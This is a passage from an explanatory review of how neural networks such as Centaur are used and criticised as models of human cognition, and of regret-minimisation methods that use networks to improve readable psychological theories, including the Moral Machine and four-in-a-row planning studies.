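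In all of these tests, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and was then given the person's actual choice. The researchers also ran it "open-loop", feeding it its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In the Horizon Task, its average reward was 54.12, close to the human average of 52.78. In the two-step task, some simulated players were model-free, some were model-based and some were mixtures, as among people. In another test, Centaur predicted the moves of human players in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but those of an artificial player with matching statistics with only 35 per cent. People had also been worse at predicting the artificial player, so the researchers counted the lower accuracy in Centaur's favour.

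### What its makers claim

Binz and colleagues describe Centaur, a model that predicts behaviour in many settings, as a first step towards a theory. They say that future research should "translate this domain-general computational model into a unified theory of human cognition". They suggest that researchers could study Centaur's representations to form hypotheses about people, or train networks with different designs on Psych-101 and see which designs fit best. As an example of how Centaur can guide theory, they used it to improve a readable model of how people choose between products.

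According to *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint claimed that Centaur was the first true unified model of human cognition. The published claim is more modest, and Binz kept to it in the abstract of his 2026 conference talk, *Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, which describes a widely predictive model as a first step towards a unified theory.

### A memory for 256 digits

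Jeffrey Bowers had already criticised networks as models of vision. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, he and his colleagues argue that Binz's team never gave Centaur severe tests, that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and that it would offer little theoretical insight even if it had them.

A test is severe if a model with the wrong mechanism would probably fail it. An average score over millions of choices is not a very severe test, because a model can predict most choices well and still miss the effect that an experiment was designed to reveal. Suppose people forget the middle of a list more often than its ends. A model that predicted the right overall amount of forgetting but spread it evenly over the list could score fairly well while missing this effect, which is what interests a memory theorist.

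Bowers and his colleagues ran their own tests on Centaur to show that it lacks human limits. They told *Science* (*Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, 2025) that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in a millisecond, which no person can do.

The memory result is easy to understand because everything in a language model's prompt stays available to it, so a digit from 200 places back is not lost as it would be for a person. Psych-101 includes memory experiments, but training on them evidently didn't give Centaur a memory limit that carries over to a simple test of digits. This matters because the *Nature* paper presents Centaur as a model of "any experiment expressible in natural language".

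The *Nature* paper reports that people took longer to make choices that Centaur was less certain about. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87 per cent of the variance in response times, compared with 77 per cent for one based on the cognitive models. So Centaur's predictions contain information about which choices take people longer, even though it can produce impossible response times when asked to predict them.

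The objection about insight doesn't depend on these results, and would stand even if Centaur forgot digits exactly as people do. Bowers makes it with the same clock analogy as Guest and Martin. It is an objection to treating Centaur as an explanation, and doesn't settle whether researchers can use Centaur to find one. Other scientists quoted in the story were more hopeful about that. The neuroscientist Blake Richards thought studies of Centaur's internal workings could be valuable, and Katherine Storrs said the work "may end up paying off scientifically in the long run".

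### Removing the task

You can tell a lot about a person's next choice from their past ones, because some people tend to repeat themselves and others to alternate, whatever the experiment is about. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu found that Centaur relies heavily on such habits. It beat cognitive models even when its prompt didn't describe any task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when Xie and Zhu removed the choice history.

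Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made three changes to the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. In one of these tasks, participants decide whether to plant trees that differ in how leafy and branchy they are. Liu and Ding removed the instructions, removed everything except the list of keys pressed, or replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. They reasoned that Centaur should have done much worse than the cognitive models in the first two cases and answered J every time in the third.

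Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading. When given only the list of keys, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But they found that it did significantly better with the original prompts in every comparison, so it made some use of the removed information.

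The misleading instructions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the rest of the prompt still showed that the participant did not always press J. Centaur is meant to predict that participant's choices, and a person asked to do the same would also conclude that the participant was ignoring the instruction to press J. Removing the instructions isn't decisive either, because the record of the tree task still includes how leafy each tree was and how many points it earned, so a reader can work out roughly what the task was. The results with only the list of keys are harder to dismiss, because they show that Centaur can beat a cognitive model on some tasks without any information about what the person was choosing between.

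Oh and Gobet have since run a more thorough version of these tests, on eight smaller models trained on Psych-101 and 27 of its experiments. They measured how much of a model's advantage over random guessing survived each change:

*R* = (ln *k* − score after the change) / (ln *k* − original score)

Here *k* is the number of options, and ln *k* is the score for guessing. With two options, guessing scores 0.693. If a model scored 0.443 with the full prompt and 0.483 without instructions, it would have kept 0.21/0.25, or 84 per cent, of its advantage over guessing.

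That is also the average they found after removing the instructions, which agrees with Liu and Ding. The important new test kept the layout of every trial but replaced its contents with vague phrases such as "some points" and "a shape". *R* then fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing, and to −0.26 when only the choice history was left. Xie and Zhu's result held for the two sequential tasks they had examined, but not for the average experiment.

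These results are strong evidence against the idea that choice history is enough. But a model that merely lacked information could have scored zero by guessing. A negative *R* means that the altered prompts led the models to assign high probabilities to wrong choices, perhaps because such prompts were absent from their training. The drop may therefore overstate how much the models normally rely on the contents of each trial.

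A further test shuffles the earlier trials instead of using vague prompts. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects. Each set of objects was independent of the others, so shuffling should not have changed the models' predictions, and it hardly did. In another experiment, people chose between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, and each offer depended on the person's previous answer. Shuffling changed the models' predictions in this experiment.

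Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's findings for its 2026 article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response when it published. The *Nature* paper contains a partial answer. In open-loop simulation, Centaur had no human choices to imitate but still earned as much as people do, which a model that only continued habits would have had trouble doing. Habits also can't easily explain why Centaur predicted human players better than it predicted an artificial player with matching statistics. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the broader programme was "not refuted", partly because Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks, but that they had done enough to shift the burden of proof.

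### Letting the model play alone

The open-loop simulations are important to Centaur's defence. Namazova and colleagues examined them more closely to see whether researchers could use Centaur as a simulated participant, trying out experiments on it before running them on people. Even a simulator that explains nothing has to behave like a person when nobody corrects it after each trial.

Predicting a person's choices one at a time is much easier than simulating the whole sequence. Suppose that in a slot-machine experiment, machine A pays out more often for the first 50 trials and machine B for the next 50. An idealised participant picks A for 55 trials, notices the change, and picks B for the other 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the participant's previous choice is wrong only once in 99 predictions. But if the same model starts with A and continues from its own choices, it never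 switches to B.

Centaur had a milder form of this problem. When the researchers ran it on such a task, its average behaviour changed only weakly after the switch, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine throughout. Llama predicted individual choices less well than Centaur but reversed its choices more clearly. The comparison is limited because its reference data came from a simple learning model, not from people, though people do reverse their choices within several trials of such a switch.

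The team used human data for the Horizon Task. People choose the better machine less often at the start of a long game, because they are still exploring, and more often towards the end. Centaur's simulated choices did not differ clearly between long and short games, and they did not improve during long games the way people's did.

Binz and colleagues had reported human-like simulations of the same task. The two results may be compatible, because the teams measured different things. The *Nature* paper compared average rewards and the overall level of exploration, and a simulated player can match people on both while exploring at the wrong times. If Centaur did this, its simulations reproduced the averages but missed the effect that the Horizon Task is designed to measure, which is the kind of failure Bowers and colleagues worry about.

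Centaur also did badly on a card-sorting test that was not in Psych-101. Participants sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and have to notice when the rule changes. Centaur kept using old rules and stopped following correct ones far more often than people did. A model designed for the test was better at both predicting and simulating people's behaviour.

These failures are a problem for exploration as well as simulation. Researchers can hardly use a network to get ideas about why people explore more in long games if the network doesn't explore more in them.

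### Behaviour without cognition

Orr and colleagues make a more basic objection in *Not Even Wrong*. They think Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition, towards a unified model of behaviour with no cognition in it. Their standard comes from Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence who complained in 1973 that psychologists had many isolated findings and many isolated models. Newell wanted a single set of mechanisms that could account for behaviour in every task. Researchers have since developed two well-known systems of this kind, Soar and ACT-R. (Christian Lebiere, one of Orr's co-authors, helped to develop ACT-R.)

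A theory of this kind rules out some kinds of behaviour. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows memories to become easier to recall the longer they are left alone. But Orr and colleagues think Centaur could learn to predict data in which this happened as readily as real data, since it can learn almost any statistical pattern. If they are right, its success with human data reveals little about how human memory differs from other possible kinds of memory.

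Newell also listed criteria for a theory of the mind. According to Orr and colleagues, the supplement to the *Nature* paper says that Centaur is the first model to satisfy most of them. Their own verdicts on the finished model are less generous:

| Newell's criterion | Does Centaur meet it? |
|---|---|
| Behave as an almost arbitrary function of the environment | No, its knowledge is frozen |
| Operate in real time | Unspecified |
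| Behave rationally and adaptively | Unspecified |
| Use vast amounts of knowledge | Yes |
| Cope with errors and the unexpected | Yes, but hard to judge |
| Integrate diverse knowledge | Maybe |
| Use language | Yes |
| Have a sense of self | No |
| Learn from the environment | Not in the usual sense |
| Develop its abilities as a child does | Unknown |
| Arise through evolution | Unknown |
| Be realisable in a brain | No |

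Some of these verdicts are debatable. Centaur's weights don't change during an experiment, but its predictions do change as the record of choices and payoffs grows, and many psychologists would call it learning if a person changed in a similar way. Whether this counts as learning from the environment depends on whether the criterion is about behaviour or about how a system stores what it has learned.

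The same paper raises a practical problem that has had less attention. Centaur is given a text description of each experiment, whereas the original participants often saw pictures and had to react quickly. In a go/no-go task, for example, people press a key for some signals and hold back for others, and the hard part is stopping in time. Nobody has tested people on the text version that Centaur gets. If people behaved differently with it, Centaur would be predicting the results of a different experiment from the one it was given.

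The sequel, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026), turns this point into an argument that Centaur isn't general at all. The argument uses an imaginary demon that can see exactly what procedure any agent uses for any task. The demon compares all 12,720 pairs of Centaur's 160 experiments and finds that, although the stories differ, the task is always to read the beginning of a story about a participant and continue it.

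This is a helpful description of what Centaur does, but it doesn't settle whether the model is general. At a similarly abstract level, human participants also do the same thing in every experiment, since they take in information and press keys. Orr and colleagues would answer that people use different mental procedures for different tasks, but Centaur may also carry out different computations for a memory test and a gamble, even though it uses the same layers for both. Finding out would require looking inside the model, which isn't part of the thought experiment.

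### The Lapiths against the Centaur

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, try to quantify what is missing. They say that crediting a system with human mental processes because it produces human-like results is an "ascription fallacy", much like the one Guest and Martin describe. They propose instead to list what must happen in a person's mind according to a theory and check whether the model does it.

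For the two-step task, they require a system to update its estimates after each reward, to work out the value of a first choice from where it is likely to lead, and to remember the first choice until the reward arrives. They split the memory requirement into keeping the information and having limited capacity, each worth one sixth of the total. Centaur keeps the information, but they judge that it meets none of the other requirements. Its structural score is therefore 1/6, and the remaining 5/6 counts as functional, meaning Centaur gets similar results in some other way.

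This method makes the standard explicit, but it measures agreement with a theory that psychologists already hold, which is a drawback for anyone looking for new theories. If people did the two-step task in a way nobody had thought of, a network that did it the same way would get a low score. The theory is also open to dispute. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare, whose magic-carpet data the *Nature* paper used, concluded in 2020 that people mostly use model-based inference in this task.

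Da Pelo and colleagues also tested five other language models that had not been trained on Psych-101. They report that, when given information about how rewards worked in the two-step task, these models matched human choices about as well as Centaur did. If so, a good score on this task is easier to get than the *Nature* paper suggests. But the comparison is rough, and the researchers describe it as only descriptive. They couldn't read the models' probabilities directly, so they asked for each of 300 decisions 150 times and counted the answers. They used a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer almost every time, so the counts are a poor guide to the probabilities the model assigns to the other answers.

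They make a stronger case about the brain. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's representations predicted fMRI responses better than Llama's, and took this as a sign that training on behaviour had made the representations more human-like. The improvement was consistent for people doing the two-step task, but for people reading sentences the correlation rose by an average of only 0.007, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant in any single layer. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that people and models can resemble each other in this way because both process the same task, even if they use different steps.

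### What size buys

Binz's group has since assembled Psych-201, which is 3.5 times the size of Psych-101. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that the extra training used to turn a language model into a helpful assistant makes it worse at matching human behaviour. Oh and Gobet therefore started from models without this training when they investigated whether Centaur needed to be so large.

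For new participants in familiar experiments, model size mattered much less than training on Psych-101. The training improved the average model's score by 0.188, whereas going from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights improved it by only 0.019. Models with three to eight billion weights did as well as a reproduction of Centaur when their adapters were the size of Centaur's, and 0.6 billion weights were enough when the adapters were four times as large. More data of the same kind would not help much either, since each doubling of the training set brought a smaller improvement than the last.

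On new experiments, though, larger models did better, with no sign of levelling off. All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one on new participants, but only three beat it on the 18 new experiments from Psych-201. There is a hint of the same pattern in the *Nature* paper, where a version of Centaur with eight billion weights predicted familiar experiments well but generalised less reliably.

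Oh and Gobet agree with the critics that such models aren't theories, because they "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". Like Ma and Peters, they propose using such models to estimate noise ceilings, so that psychologists can see, trial by trial, where a theory falls short. For this purpose it doesn't matter that Centaur's memory is unlike a person's or that it plays slot machines badly on its own, as long as it predicts people well. But the ceiling can be trusted only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101, and psychologists might most want a ceiling for new experiments, where these models are least reliable.

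Agreement among the models also doesn't prove that they have reached the true limit. They all learned from the same data by the same method, so they could all be missing the same thing. Oh and Gobet acknowledge this possibility, and some evidence suggests that Centaur did miss something. CORE, the much smaller model that Binz and Schulz built from psychological principles, later predicted people's choices better overall.

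## Regret minimisation: using a network to find what a theory misses

A network can be used in place of the noise ceiling, as Ma and Peters suggest. If it predicts people's choices much better than a cognitive model does, the cognitive model must be missing some regularity. We can conclude this without knowing how the network works, because the conclusion depends only on the network's accuracy on held-out data.

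But the network may be missing something too. Binz and Schulz tested Centaur and their own model, CORE, on 597,873 held-out choices, some of them from experiments that were new to Centaur. Centaur's negative log-likelihood averaged 0.65 per choice, while CORE's was lower, and therefore better, at 0.44. A researcher who treated Centaur's score as the best possible would have wrongly thought that a theory scoring 0.65 had nothing left to explain.

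A gap in overall accuracy shows that something is missing, but not what. To find out, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, proposed comparing the two models case by case. Their procedure goes like this:

1. Collect a large set of people's choices that covers many versions of a problem.
2. Train a network to predict the choices.
3. Fit a simple, readable cognitive model to the same choices.
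4. List the cases where the two models' predictions differ most.
5. Look for something these cases have in common, add it to the cognitive model, and fit the model again.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the two models predict about equally well.
7. Test any new effects in separate experiments.

In machine learning, "regret" is the difference between how well a system did and how well it could have done. Scientific regret minimisation applies this idea to theories. A cognitive model should lose credit only for missing something that another model predicted, not for failing to predict a coin toss.

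### Why not compare the model with the data?

Psychologists have long improved their models by studying the cases where a model's predictions are furthest from the data, but in a large dataset many of the biggest gaps are due to chance.

In a made-up dataset, 25 people answer each of 1,010 dilemmas. In 1,000 of the dilemmas, people in general are evenly split, and the cognitive model correctly predicts 50 per cent for each option. The other ten all involve children. In these, 70 per cent of people in general prefer the first option, but the model still predicts 50 per cent. A researcher lists every dilemma where the observed percentage is at least 26 points away from the model's prediction. The list will have about 18 entries. About 15 of them will be flukes, because when people in general are evenly split, a sample of 25 will still split 19 to 6, or more unevenly, about 1.5 per cent of the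 time. Only three or four of the ten real errors will be on the list.

A network does better because it pools the answers to similar dilemmas. The ten dilemmas with children have 250 answers in total, which is enough to show that the true figure is near 70 per cent. If the network's predictions are never off by more than 5 points, they differ from the cognitive model's by at most 5 points in the ordinary dilemmas and at least 15 points in the ten with children, so all ten real errors come at the top of the list.

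The algebra makes the condition clearer. Let *f* be the true percentage for a dilemma, *y* the observed one, *g* the cognitive model's prediction and *h* the network's. If σ² is the variance of the noise, then on average

(*y* − *g*)² = (*f* − *g*)² + σ²

(*h* − *g*)² = (*f* − *g*)² + 2(*f* − *g*)(*h* − *f*) + (*h* − *f*)²

Researchers want to know the first term on the right, the model's true error. Agrawal and colleagues argue that the network is the better guide when the extra terms in the second equation add up to less than σ². For an evenly split dilemma in the example, σ² is 0.5 × 0.5 / 25 = 0.01, while the network's squared error is at most 0.05² = 0.0025.

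This condition is only a rough guide, since the middle term can be negative. If the truth is 70 per cent and both models predict 50, the extra terms come to −0.08 + 0.04 = −0.04, which easily satisfies the condition. But the gap between the two models is then zero, so the method can't find an error that the network shares with the theory.

Collecting answers to more dilemmas also doesn't help if researchers keep comparing the model with the raw data, because the largest fluke among a million dilemmas will be bigger than the largest among a thousand. The extra data does usually make the network more accurate. Researchers can't observe *f*, so they can't check directly whether they have enough data. As a rule of thumb, Agrawal and colleagues switched from the raw data to the network once it predicted people's answers better than the cognitive model did.

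### Whom should the car save?

Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on the Moral Machine, an online game in which a driverless car is about to kill one of two groups and players decide whether it should stay in its lane or swerve. The groups can include 20 kinds of character, such as girls, old men, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats, and the characters may be crossing the road legally or illegally. They used the 15,226,477 decisions in which the car was empty and both groups were pedestrians.

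Their starting model gave each side a value:

*v* = Σ*u*ᵢ*l*ᵢ + Σλₘ*f*ₘ

Here *l*ᵢ is the number of characters of type *i* on that side, and *u*ᵢ is how much people value each one. The second sum adds the strength λₘ of each moral principle that applies (*f*ₘ is 1 if the principle applies and 0 otherwise). The model started with two principles. One penalised saving a side if that required the car to swerve, and the other penalised saving a side that was crossing illegally. The probability of saving the left side was e^*v*ₗ / (e^*v*ₗ + e^*v*ᵣ), where *v*ₗ and *v*ᵣ are the values of the left and right sides. This model had 22 adjustable numbers. The network had more than 3,000 and could assign different values to a girl on the left and a girl on the right. It did worse than the cognitive model on small samples of the data and better on large ones.

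The raw data were a poor guide to what the cognitive model missed. In the dilemma where they differed most from the model, 99.4 per cent of 649 players apparently chose to kill four people and save a dog and three cats. The model predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent of players killed the people, so the network's prediction was almost certainly closer to the truth. The 99.4 per cent figure looks more like a fault in the data than the noise Agrawal and colleagues call it, because chance could hardly produce it with 649 independent players. The network did not reproduce it because nothing similar happened in related dilemmas.

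The biggest gaps between the network and the cognitive model were much more informative. Many involved a person crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally in the other lane. In one example from *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), the team's earlier analysis of a smaller part of the data, players chose between a pregnant woman and a cat, and 77.9 per cent saved the woman. The network predicted 79.7 per cent and the cognitive model 41.1 per cent.

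To see the model's error with made-up values, suppose the woman is worth 1 and the cat 0.2, and the penalties are 0.6 for crossing illegally and 0.5 for making the car swerve. The woman's side then has a value of 1 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1, which is lower than the cat's, so the model gives her only a 43 per cent chance of being saved. Players seem to follow a further principle, that people come before animals regardless of the traffic signals. If this principle adds 1.5 to her side, her chance rises to 77 per cent.

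Another group of large gaps pointed to a preference for the young over the old. This contrast and the previous one were among six that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the game, and the team added all six to the model. Later rounds produced finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and then combinations of principles.

| Model | Correct predictions on held-out dilemmas (%) |
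|---|---|
| Values of the characters only | 71.9 |
| With penalties for swerving and crossing illegally | 75.6 |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0 |
| With finer contrasts | 76.4 |
| With combinations of two features | 76.4 |
| With combinations of three features | 76.8 |
| Network | 76.8 |

The final model matched the network and remained readable, because every term has a meaning and a weight. However, four of the six contrasts came from the designers' list rather than from the gaps. The final model also improved on the starting model by only 1.2 percentage points, though a small average difference can hide large errors in particular dilemmas, as it did for the woman and the cat.

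The study's last step makes it convincing. The team recruited 2,086 people for three preregistered experiments, whose predictions it had published in advance. In the first, participants chose whether to save a person or a dog from death, and they saved criminals less often than other people. The difference ranged from 11 to 28 per cent and was statistically significant in all 18 comparisons.

Few psychologists would have thought to look for the second effect. In an additive model, adding a woman to each side of a choice between a girl and an old woman changes nothing, because she adds the same value to both sides. It also made little difference to players, unless the girl's side was crossing illegally. Then they were harsher on that side when it included the woman, as if a child alone couldn't be blamed for breaking the law. In the new experiment, the team found three of the four differences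 they had predicted, and no difference in seven of the eight comparisons where they had predicted none.

In the third effect, players treated crossing without a signal as about halfway between crossing legally and crossing illegally when the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, but almost like crossing illegally when it was heading for a man or a large person. All eight of the team's predictions about this effect held up.

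### The best expert against the majority

Few psychologists have 15 million decisions to train a network on. Binz and colleagues suggested using Centaur in place of such a network, since it has already learned from many experiments, and they tested the idea on a study with fewer than 100 participants. In each trial, participants saw two products and chose the one they thought was better. Four experts had either approved or disapproved of each product. When the best expert approved only one of the two products, that product was the better one 90 per cent of the time. For the other experts, the figures were 80, 70 and 60 per cent.

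The original study considered three strategies: counting approvals, adding them up with more weight for better experts, and "take the best", which means following the best expert who favours one product over the other. Binz and colleagues asked a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. One of its suggestions was a two-step rule in which people choose the product with more approvals and follow the best expert if there is a tie. The researchers turned this rule into equations, and it fitted the choices better than any of the original three strategies. But its AIC was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better), so the rule left out much of what was predictable in people's choices.

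The team then looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage over the rule was greatest. In all of them, the participant had chosen the product with fewer approvals, but a better expert had approved it. The rule doesn't allow this, because it consults the best expert only after a tie. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the two steps with a weighted average:

value of a product = σ × (take-the-best score) + (1 − σ) × (number of approvals)

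The take-the-best score weights the four experts' approvals, from best expert to worst, at 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so each expert outweighs all the worse ones combined. Each participant has their own σ, between 0 and 1, and β, which controls how consistently they choose the product with the higher value.

Suppose that only the best expert approves of product A, while only the two worst experts approve of product B. A has a take-the-best score of 1 and one approval, while B has a score of 0.375 and two approvals. For someone with a σ of 0.8, A is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, and B is worth 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. If β is 5, the chance of choosing A is 1/(1 + e^(−5 × 0.3)), or 82 per cent. With the same β, the two-step rule gives A a chance of less than 1 per cent. A few choices like this are enough to make the rule score very badly.

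The weighted average had an AIC of 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's. The experiment was in Psych-101, but the participants were not in Centaur's training data, so Oh and Gobet would trust the ceiling in this sort of case.

Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine the two simple strategies instead of adding up weighted approvals, but the algebra doesn't support so sharp a contrast. With σ at 0.8, the formula gives exactly the same values as adding up approvals with weights of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The weighted strategy in the original comparison had fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the study gives good evidence against those weights. It doesn't show whether a person mixes two strategies or adds up approvals with weights that fall more steeply, since these are the same model in different words. Researchers might be able to tell the two apart by recording which ratings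 people look at and in what order.

### Automating the search

A person still had to look at the ten choices and notice what they had in common. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, call this the "method of staring" and assign it to another language model, Qwen3-32B. Their system, ASMR, fits a cognitive model to each participant and selects every choice for which Centaur's log-likelihood is at least 0.05 higher than the cognitive model's. It then prompts Qwen3 with these choices, the model's program code and a short description of the experiment to write an improved program. The system repeats this five times.

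On the same product experiment, the team ran the system ten times starting from each of the three original strategies. The final models had an average AIC of 80.72, and the best had 71.73, nearly identical to the score of the model that people had found by hand. The good models tended to give extra weight to the best expert, much as the weighted average does.

This is impressive for a system that sees only a model's failures. However, the standard deviation of the final scores was 17.05, so some runs ended well short of Centaur, and a researcher would need to run the system several times. The three starting points were also less varied than they sound. In the code, all three add up approvals and differ only in the weights, so the system always began with a model of roughly the right form. A harder test would start it from a model of the wrong form, or use an experiment whose answer nobody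 has worked out yet.

### A gap that stayed open

The method has had less success with planning. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, studied a game like noughts and crosses in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They used 10,874,547 games played by more than 1.2 million people on a mobile app. The cognitive model had already done well in earlier tests. It scores a position by adding up patterns such as three pieces in a row, looks several moves ahead, drops unpromising moves, and sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do.

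The team trained 25 networks of increasing size until making them bigger hardly helped. The best one correctly predicted 41.7 per cent of people's moves in held-out games, compared with 34.9 per cent for the cognitive model. Its average negative log-likelihood was 1.87, against 2.17 for the cognitive model, which left a gap of 0.30 to explain.

Raw data would have been almost useless, because after the first few moves most positions occurred only once, and one person's move is weak evidence of what people in general would do. The model favoured a different move from the one the person made in about 2.7 million positions. Many of the worst mismatches were blunders, such as failing to notice a winning move, and the network had not predicted them either.

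By sorting positions according to how much the network and the model disagreed, Kuperwajs and colleagues found three possible improvements:

- People often open in a corner, especially the top left, although it gives them no advantage. Adding this preference helped slightly.
- The model often ignored an opponent who was about to win. It gave attacking moves such high scores that it dropped the defensive ones before looking ahead. Giving immediate threats a weight of their own solved this.
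- People sometimes build or block rows that have no room left for a fourth piece. The team added these "phantom features" to the model, but its predictions on held-out games got no better.

The first two changes together reduced the gap by about 0.03, a tenth of the total. The network's predictions showed where the model went wrong, but not what idea was missing. The researchers still don't know whether their idea about the phantom features was wrong or whether they built the right idea into the model incorrectly.

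The successful changes may also reveal little about people. Researchers already knew that players try to stop an opponent from winning. They were surprised that a carefully tested model did not do this, because of an unnoticed interaction between two of its parts. Finding such a fault is useful, but it is closer to debugging than to discovering a new fact about planning.

Kuperwajs and colleagues admit that the method isn't worth the effort for every task. If an experiment has only a few situations, researchers can collect enough answers in each one to compare their model with the data directly.

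### Describing the network instead

Another way to use the gap is to keep the cognitive models unchanged and use them to describe the network. Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, used data from 965 people who chose among four doors for up to 150 rounds, while the points behind each door slowly changed. Their network predicted each choice from the previous four choices and rewards, and was right 72.3 per cent of the time. A standard learning model, which estimates each door's value from past rewards and tends to pick the door with the highest estimate, was right 68.2 per cent of the time.

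To find out what the learning model was missing, the researchers trained a second network that saw only people's choices and not their rewards. It was right 69.9 per cent of the time, more often than the learning model. This doesn't mean that people ignored the rewards, since somebody who picks the same door four times in a row has probably been doing well there. To separate the two influences, the team made up sequences in which following the rewards and continuing a pattern led to different choices. The table shows how likely each model thought a particular next choice was:

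| Last four doors | Last four rewards | Next door | Learning model | Choices-only network | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 1 | 18% | 78% | 77% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 80, 60, 40, 20 | 1 | 10% | 78% | 11% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 20, 30, 70, 80 | 4 | 48% | 4% | 82% |

The full network agreed with the learning model when the rewards clearly favoured staying or leaving, but otherwise it predicted that people would continue the pattern. Fintz and colleagues conclude that people who don't know which option is best may explore in a predictable order, rather than at random as psychologists have often assumed. Luo's team, however, had used networks to argue that much of people's exploration in the Horizon Task is random. Both can be right, since the tasks are different and a person's choices can be partly random and partly habitual.

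The evidence for the habit is indirect, though. No participant faced the made-up sequences, so the table describes the network, and the conclusion about people assumes that the network would still predict people's choices well on those sequences. The learning model was deliberately simple, and psychologists already have versions with a tendency to repeat the last choice, which might account for the first row of the table. The experiment also paid no money for points, and people with more at stake might rely less on habit.

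### From a better fit to a tested theory

A network will learn any regularity that helps it predict, even if it is unrelated to the mental capacity under study. The preference for the top left corner is real, but it may have more to do with how people use a screen than with how they plan. Agrawal and colleagues mention a worse case from medicine, where networks that diagnosed illness from scans had picked up information specific to particular hospitals. This is less of a worry than it might be for networks trained on Psych-101. Oh and Gobet estimate that 75.7 per cent of what such models use comes from what participants saw and what happened after their choices, and 11.7 per cent from the layout of the text.

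Agrawal and colleagues see the person who inspects the gaps as a safeguard, because a psychologist can refuse to add a feature that makes no psychological sense. This is a good reason to be cautious about ASMR, which removes that person. But people also readily find meaning in coincidences, so the safeguard works only if somebody tests the new feature afterwards.

The method also keeps the form of the theory it starts from, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. In the Moral Machine study, each round added more terms to a sum. With enough terms, a sum can imitate almost any pattern of choices, including one that people produce without adding anything up. If people make moral judgements by checking rules in order, the procedure would never have revealed it. Researchers would have kept adding exceptions, much as astronomers once added circles to Ptolemy's system. They can reduce this risk by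 starting from several theories of different forms and seeing which one needs the fewest repairs.

A model that predicts very well can still fail to behave like people. When Binz and Schulz used CORE to generate choices itself, it reproduced only 50 of the 67 effects they tested. They call good fit "a necessary but not sufficient requirement".

Of the studies in this section, only the Moral Machine study tested its discoveries in new experiments, which confirmed the effects more firmly than the explanations. Agrawal and colleagues think people deny criminals a protection they give to other human beings. But people would also save criminals less often if they simply valued them less. The team replies that their model already gave criminals a lower value and still needed an exception for them. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the model's fit to the original data, and the new experiment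 didn't test it.

Researchers can also use a model's failures to decide which experiment to run next. *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem* (2026) describes a method that looks for tasks where the current model behaves least like an agent well adapted to the task. In experiments with people, the method settled within about six rounds on a few kinds of task, such as detecting a change or a rare event. Models trained on people's behaviour in these tasks predicted behaviour in new kinds of task better than models trained on randomly chosen tasks, and needed less data. The method assumes that people adapt well where the model does not. If people also fail at a task, a large gap between the model and the well-adapted agent may mean that the model is right.

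## Readable models: turning a good predictor into a theory people can state

Regret minimisation produces a readable model by correcting an old one, usually without changing its form. Researchers have also tried to produce readable models directly. Some build most of a theory into a network and train only the uncertain parts. Others use networks so small that a person can follow every change inside them, or have a language model write short programs that predict as well as a network.

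### Training only part of a theory

Expected utility theory does not specify the shape of the curve *u*(*x*) that assigns each payoff a subjective value. Theorists have usually proposed a simple formula for it. In their study of risky choice, Peterson and colleagues instead trained a neural network to produce the curve and kept the rest of the theory unchanged.

The trained model is still an expected utility theory, and probably close to the best one for these data. If a less restricted model predicts better, the problem must be one of the theory's assumptions, not a badly chosen formula.

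The team used this to test the assumptions one at a time. Moving from expected utility theory to prospect theory raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. The team then let a network combine a gamble's payoffs and probabilities in any way, provided that it valued each gamble separately. This helped more than the previous step. The biggest improvement came from letting the value of each gamble depend on the other gamble.

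The learned curves looked much like the ones theorists had drawn by hand. Extra money mattered less as the amount grew, and the curve for losses did not mirror the curve for gains. The networks also overweighted small probabilities, though much less than most earlier work had suggested. These familiar results show that the method can find what psychologists already had good reason to believe.

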